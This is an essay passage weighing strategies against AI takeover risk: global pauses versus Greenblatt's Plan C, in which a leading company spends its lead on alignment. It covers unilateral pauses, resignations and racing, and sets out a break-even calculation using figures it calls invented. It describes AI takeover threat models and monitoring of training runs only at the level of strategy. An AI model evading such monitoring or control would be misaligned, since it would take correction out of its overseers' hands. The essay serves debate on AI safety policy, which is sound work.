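Alexander supports a global pause, so most people in this dispute have the same first choice. They disagree about whether preparing for a race makes a pause harder to get, what the odds of survival are with and without that preparation, and whether anyone has the right to help build such a technology.

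### What the letters mean

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to keep AI from taking over.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
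| D | A small team in a company whose leaders offer little support | Very little, and with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, and advised people to work mainly on Plans C and D. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months, and perhaps makeshift methods, to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research.

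Alexander uses only two letters. Plan A covers every route to a global pause, including the managed slowdown in AI 2040 and the longer halt that MIRI wants. Plan C covers everything else, but mainly a future in which safety-minded companies get ahead and spend their lead on alignment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, breaks that future into four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead as much as they can.
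2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their attention to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Dividing outcomes into only "pause" and "no pause" hides a lot, because "no pause" includes a world in which hardly anyone works on safety. Much of the dispute is about whether careful companies would turn Greenblatt's Plan C into Plan D or E if they stopped alone.

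Some advocates of a pause already prepare for not getting one. AI 2040 recommends a global deal, but it has a supplement on what a responsible company should work on without one. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the supplement includes notes on how the company's decisions should change if events don't go as expected. It is labeled a very rough draft.

### Alexander's argument

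Alexander's reasoning, as Mowshowitz summarises it, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, our survival depends heavily on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously and can carry out Plan C.
3. If those companies stop alone and their most worried employees resign, Plan C becomes much harder to carry out.
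4. Stopping alone doesn't make a global pause more likely, and may make it less likely.

So advocates should campaign for a global pause without asking the most careful companies to leave the race.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is the one about survival without a pause. If there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 93 percent chance of surviving with a pause and a 70 percent chance under Plan C, then the overall chance of survival is about 72 percent. Plan C accounts for 63 of those 72 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who thinks only about Plan A ignores most of the ways things could go well. The AI Futures Project's own estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance of a deal like Plan A supports the 10 percent figure, although that estimate is a guess.

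The argument for the third premise starts from the plans' different requirements. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying compliance. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. A campaign that persuades those people to leave helps the pause but hurts Plan C. Anthropic had made a similar point in June, warning that unilateral slowdowns could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could still be true.

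In *Three Points on AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that a company can afford to monitor a training run, and to delay it when something looks wrong, only if it is ahead of its rivals and has some market power. In Decker's view, if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not influence it. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting look much safer to Decker than to most people in this debate.

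The evidence for the fourth premise is the weakest. No leading company has stopped for long, so we don't know how rivals and governments would respond. The closest cases are the partial halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and we can't tell how much they contributed to the calls for a general slowdown that September.

### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman, and says Alexander admits this deep in the essay. In Irving's version of a pause, a leading company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It might stop only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits every company. It then invites other companies and governments to help adapt and strengthen that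 definition. If the other companies don't pause too, it starts training again.

This plan does much less damage to Plan C than the one Alexander describes. The company keeps its staff, puts more of them on alignment, and loses only part of its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops for two months while its rivals continue at the same pace, it still has a four-month lead to use later.

A two-month trial pause by one company also eases the problem Irving sees in conditional pauses, that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence, because a rival can see that the company has already stopped. The problem returns when the trial ends. The rival might have cancelled one training run and kept another, and the company would have to decide whether that counts as following its example, though it would have two months of the rival's conduct as evidence.

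Critics think the company would be wasting its lead. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and then resuming from a worse position "seems like a blunder", and would rather adjust the speed of development as the danger changes. Decker expects people to look back on a pause over the models of 2026 as silly, as many now do with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2. A company should save its lead if a month of alignment work is worth far more on the models of 2028 than on today's. But it should use the lead to pause now if it is likely to lose it anyway, or would never bring itself to stop later.

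The amount of lead a pause uses up also depends on which work stops. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for the steps that Anthropic announced in late November. Postponing the first stage of training by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a company could stop its most visible work without losing much of its lead. The company would therefore risk little by trying such a pause, but rivals would have little reason to be impressed by it.

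Lifland applies the same sequence to countries, arguing that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. Because this fallback is published, Chinese officials can read exactly what would end the pause. That is a weakness if they would rather race, but if they would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, the prospect of American companies resuming gives them a reason to sign.

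### Would resignations make the warning more believable?

Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that people who quit major AI companies and raise the alarm help to bring about a pause. The best case for this uses Fearon's idea of sinking costs. An engineer who resigns gives up a large salary and can't recover the lost pay, so resigning is better evidence of sincerity than giving an interview from inside the company. The public has reason to want such evidence, because, as Olson (2026) observes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. A voter who hears someone say that a product they are still building might kill everyone may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't quite believe it.

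A sincere resignation can still be a mistake, and it can do harm. Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a small team of worried people inside a company that mostly ignores them. If that team leaves, the company is in Plan E. So a safety researcher's resignation may do the most harm at the companies that care least about safety, which are also the ones a worried person would most like to leave. By contrast, when an engineer who makes models more capable resigns, the company slows down, which matters to Plan C only if the company was going to use its lead well. Alexander defines SURA as asking both to resign, but a campaign could easily ask only the engineer.

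Decker argues that advocates can also lose credibility by insisting that no decent person would work for an AI company. The companies will then assume that they want AI to fail, and will treat a request for a pause like a request for a ceasefire from an enemy who needs time to regroup. Decker adds that nobody will ever be able to prove that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until someone does would never end.

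Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace compares the worry to that of someone who is on fire but doesn't want you to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Grace also thinks stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much, and that involving the public is not very risky.

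Decker and Mowshowitz are mostly talking about different audiences. A wave of resignations might convince legislators but offend chief executives. Which effect matters more depends on how the pause is supposed to come about. Plan C depends on the companies' goodwill, which is useful but not essential for a pause imposed by law.

### Is preparing Plan C just racing?

Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to open racing. He compares Alexander's plan with an American technology entrepreneur's blunt call to win the race. The two differ greatly in tone, but in both, people who consider themselves the good guys build powerful AI as fast as possible so that the bad guys don't get there first.

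Buterin responds with Alexander's own older distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that Plan C is symmetric, because a Chinese company that distrusts American ones could follow it word for word. If everyone who feels responsible enough follows it, everyone races, and it doesn't help much that some really are more responsible, since the others are just as sure of themselves. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

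Buterin's four steps raise a credibility problem that doesn't depend on the ethics. During the first step, a rival sees a company hiring, building data centres and training models at full speed. The rival can't verify that the company intends to pause later, so even a company that sincerely plans to stop at the critical moment looks like one that never will. Under the assurance payoffs used earlier, a rival joins a pause only if it thinks the pause has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting, so this rival would keep racing.

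Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's "Race to the Top". Amodei insists that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting the market to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to do the same, and that a company could set a good example from second place. He's right about setting an example, but Plan C also requires a lead that the company can use up, which a company in second place doesn't have.

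The company in first place may not have much of a lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is following something close to Plan C, in which it races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to use its lead for alignment work, and then gambles on using the result to make the world safe. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, well below the two to nine months in Greenblatt's scheme. CA23 also credits the strategy as one of very few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety, and says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

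### Surrender, or refusing to take part?

Alexander answered Buterin by restating his order of preference. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the main passage. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. He rejects the idea that, when bargaining fails, the next step is to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

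He offers four analogies. He thinks both main American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want any country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible, but he stays because bad people would dominate it if good people left.

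Pace replies with analogies in which the lesser evil is itself a catastrophe. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end all human life. One country is racing to build enough of them to blackmail the world, and another is racing to do so first. In a third, Pace's company works on AI safety but switches to building a doomsday device, because its people are more upstanding than the competition and slightly better at safety.

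Ukraine's weapons threaten its enemy, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, including whoever built it. Pace's analogies are closer to what Alexander himself fears in this respect. But in Pace's first two cases, somebody has already stopped the more dangerous side and has the power to stop the other one as well. That person is like a government able to impose a pause, which is Plan A, while Alexander is asking what to do when nobody has that power. Pace's last analogy does concern an employee, who lacks that power, and it's the hardest one for Alexander because it leaves only the question of whether slightly better people should build the device.

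Some people would answer that question the same way whatever the odds. Mowshowitz starts from the view that if you're helping to build something that might kill everyone, you should stop unless you have an extremely good reason not to. He isn't a deontologist, someone who judges actions by rules as well as by their results, but he still thinks that building such a thing breaks a rule most people would accept. If the duty to stop is absolute, it doesn't matter that someone worse will take your place, just as it doesn't matter to a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution.

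Yet people who accept a duty not to build can still plan for not getting a pause, because the duty rules out only one fallback. An engineer who resigns because of this duty can work on pandemic defences, outside evaluations or alignment research at a university. A company that stops on principle can publish its safety methods for whoever continues.

### Which disputed number decides the result

For people who do care about the odds, the break-even test can show where they part ways. The earlier version treated success as harmless, but here even Plan A leaves some risk, for which Greenblatt's 7 percent will do. As before, D is the amount by which refusal raises the chance of success, p, which here means a global pause. L1 and L2 are the risks of catastrophe without one, first with Plan C ready and then without it. Refusing Plan C lowers the overall risk only if

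(p + D) × 7 + (1 − p − D) × L2 < p × 7 + (1 − p) × L1.

In the table, p is 10 percent. The other numbers are invented to represent different views, and no one in the dispute has endorsed them.

| View of Plan C | Risk without a pause, Plan C ready (L1) | Risk without a pause, Plan C refused (L2) | Refusing pays if it makes the chance of a pause more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would save many worlds | 30% | 60% | 61% |
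| It helps somewhat | 30% | 40% | 37% |
| Almost nothing works in a race | 90% | 93% | 13% |
| Preparing it speeds up the race | 50% | 48% | 6% |

Someone who holds the first view should keep Plan C unless refusing it would raise the chance of a pause from 10 to over 61 percent, an increase that a resignation campaign is unlikely to achieve. In the third row, a rise of just over three percentage points is enough to justify refusing. In the last row, refusing Plan C is worthwhile even if it makes a pause somewhat less likely, because preparing the plan is itself harmful.

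The result depends mostly on the gap between L1 and L2, which is how much good Plan C would do if the race went on. The chance of a pause, p, gets far more attention but matters much less. Raising p from 10 to 20 percent would move the figure in the first row only from 61 to 65 percent.

That gap shrinks once we allow for how Plan C could go wrong. Suppose it would cut the risk from 60 to 30 percent if a careful company carried it out, but there is only a 60 percent chance that such a company has a useful lead at the critical moment, and then only a 50 percent chance that it stops. The expected cut is 9 percentage points instead of 30, and refusing Plan C is the better choice if it makes a pause more than 25 percent likely. That would still take an unusually successful campaign. If CA23 is right about the length of the lead, the threshold should be even lower.

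Uncertainty favours keeping the plan, because a small possibility that Plan C would work very well matters a good deal. Mowshowitz respects the argument that alignment is close to hopeless in a race but isn't fully convinced by it. Someone who gives equal weight to the first and third rows has an L1 of 60 percent and an L2 of 76.5 percent, so refusal has to make a pause more than 31 percent likely to be the better choice. This result is closer to the first view than it may look, since the chance of a pause has to triple.

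Mowshowitz reasonably objects that hardly anyone chooses between whole strategies. An engineer decides whether to resign, and a donor decides where to send money. Small choices like these depend on how much of one risk is worth accepting to reduce the other. Under the first view, an action that adds one percentage point to the risk without a pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of getting a pause by at least about four points. Under the third, it needs to raise that chance by only about one point. Mowshowitz expects that reasonable forms of stopping and raising awareness would help Plan C as well, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. If he's right, these actions involve no trade-off, and even Alexander should welcome them.

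### Can a fallback that undermines the first plan still be a fallback?

NASA complained in 1984 that backup rockets would take business away from the Space Shuttle. Buterin's complaint about Plan C is similar but goes further, because a faster race changes the conditions a pause depends on, whereas buying a few rockets didn't change how the Shuttle's engines worked. Whether preparing Plan C has this effect depends on which part of it a company is preparing.

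| Part of Plan C | Does it need a lead? | Likely effect on the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on existing models | No | Small, or helpful if it turns up alarming results |
| Better security and monitoring | No | Helpful, because inspectors could use the same tools |
| An agreement among careful companies to stop | At least one of them should be ahead | Helpful, as a start on a wider agreement |
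| Faster work on capabilities to widen the lead | Yes, that is its purpose | Mostly harmful, because rivals respond by speeding up |

The first three are failure plans in the ordinary sense. They limit the damage if there is no pause, and a company could prepare them while paused. I'd call widening the lead a competing plan. A company can't do it while paused. It has to race now, before it knows whether negotiations will fail, and racing makes it more likely that the fallback will be needed.

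A supporter of Plan C could answer that a lead helps bring about a pause. As in Nash's bargaining model, a weak fallback makes a party more willing to settle, so a government that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept a joint halt. This might work between two governments that both fear the technology. But the trailing government may suspect that the leader wants to stop the race while ahead, and the trailing government also has the most to gain from cheating.

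Plan C can fail too, because a company might reach the critical moment, spend its whole lead on alignment and find the problem harder than it thought. At that point only a wider halt would help, so people who rely on Plan C need Plan A as their own fallback. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, then the plan of people who reject restraint is, in those scenarios, "to die". He thinks the case for having the option to stop, or "building the brakes", is quite strong, but he is much less sure about using it. Badly designed restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

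Each side therefore has a reason to fund some of the other's preparations, and they are partly arguing about how to divide a budget. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this privately for a long time, revising their statements in reply to each other. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, they report that they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their views.

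Practicing pauses early should appeal to nearly everyone in the dispute. Plan C requires careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves in the last months before superintelligence, when they would have more to lose by stopping than ever before. A company that has never paused for long, and has never had to judge whether a rival has really paused too, would be trying both for the first time at that point. Irving's limited pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait would both provide practice, and Lifland welcomes the wait partly for that reason.
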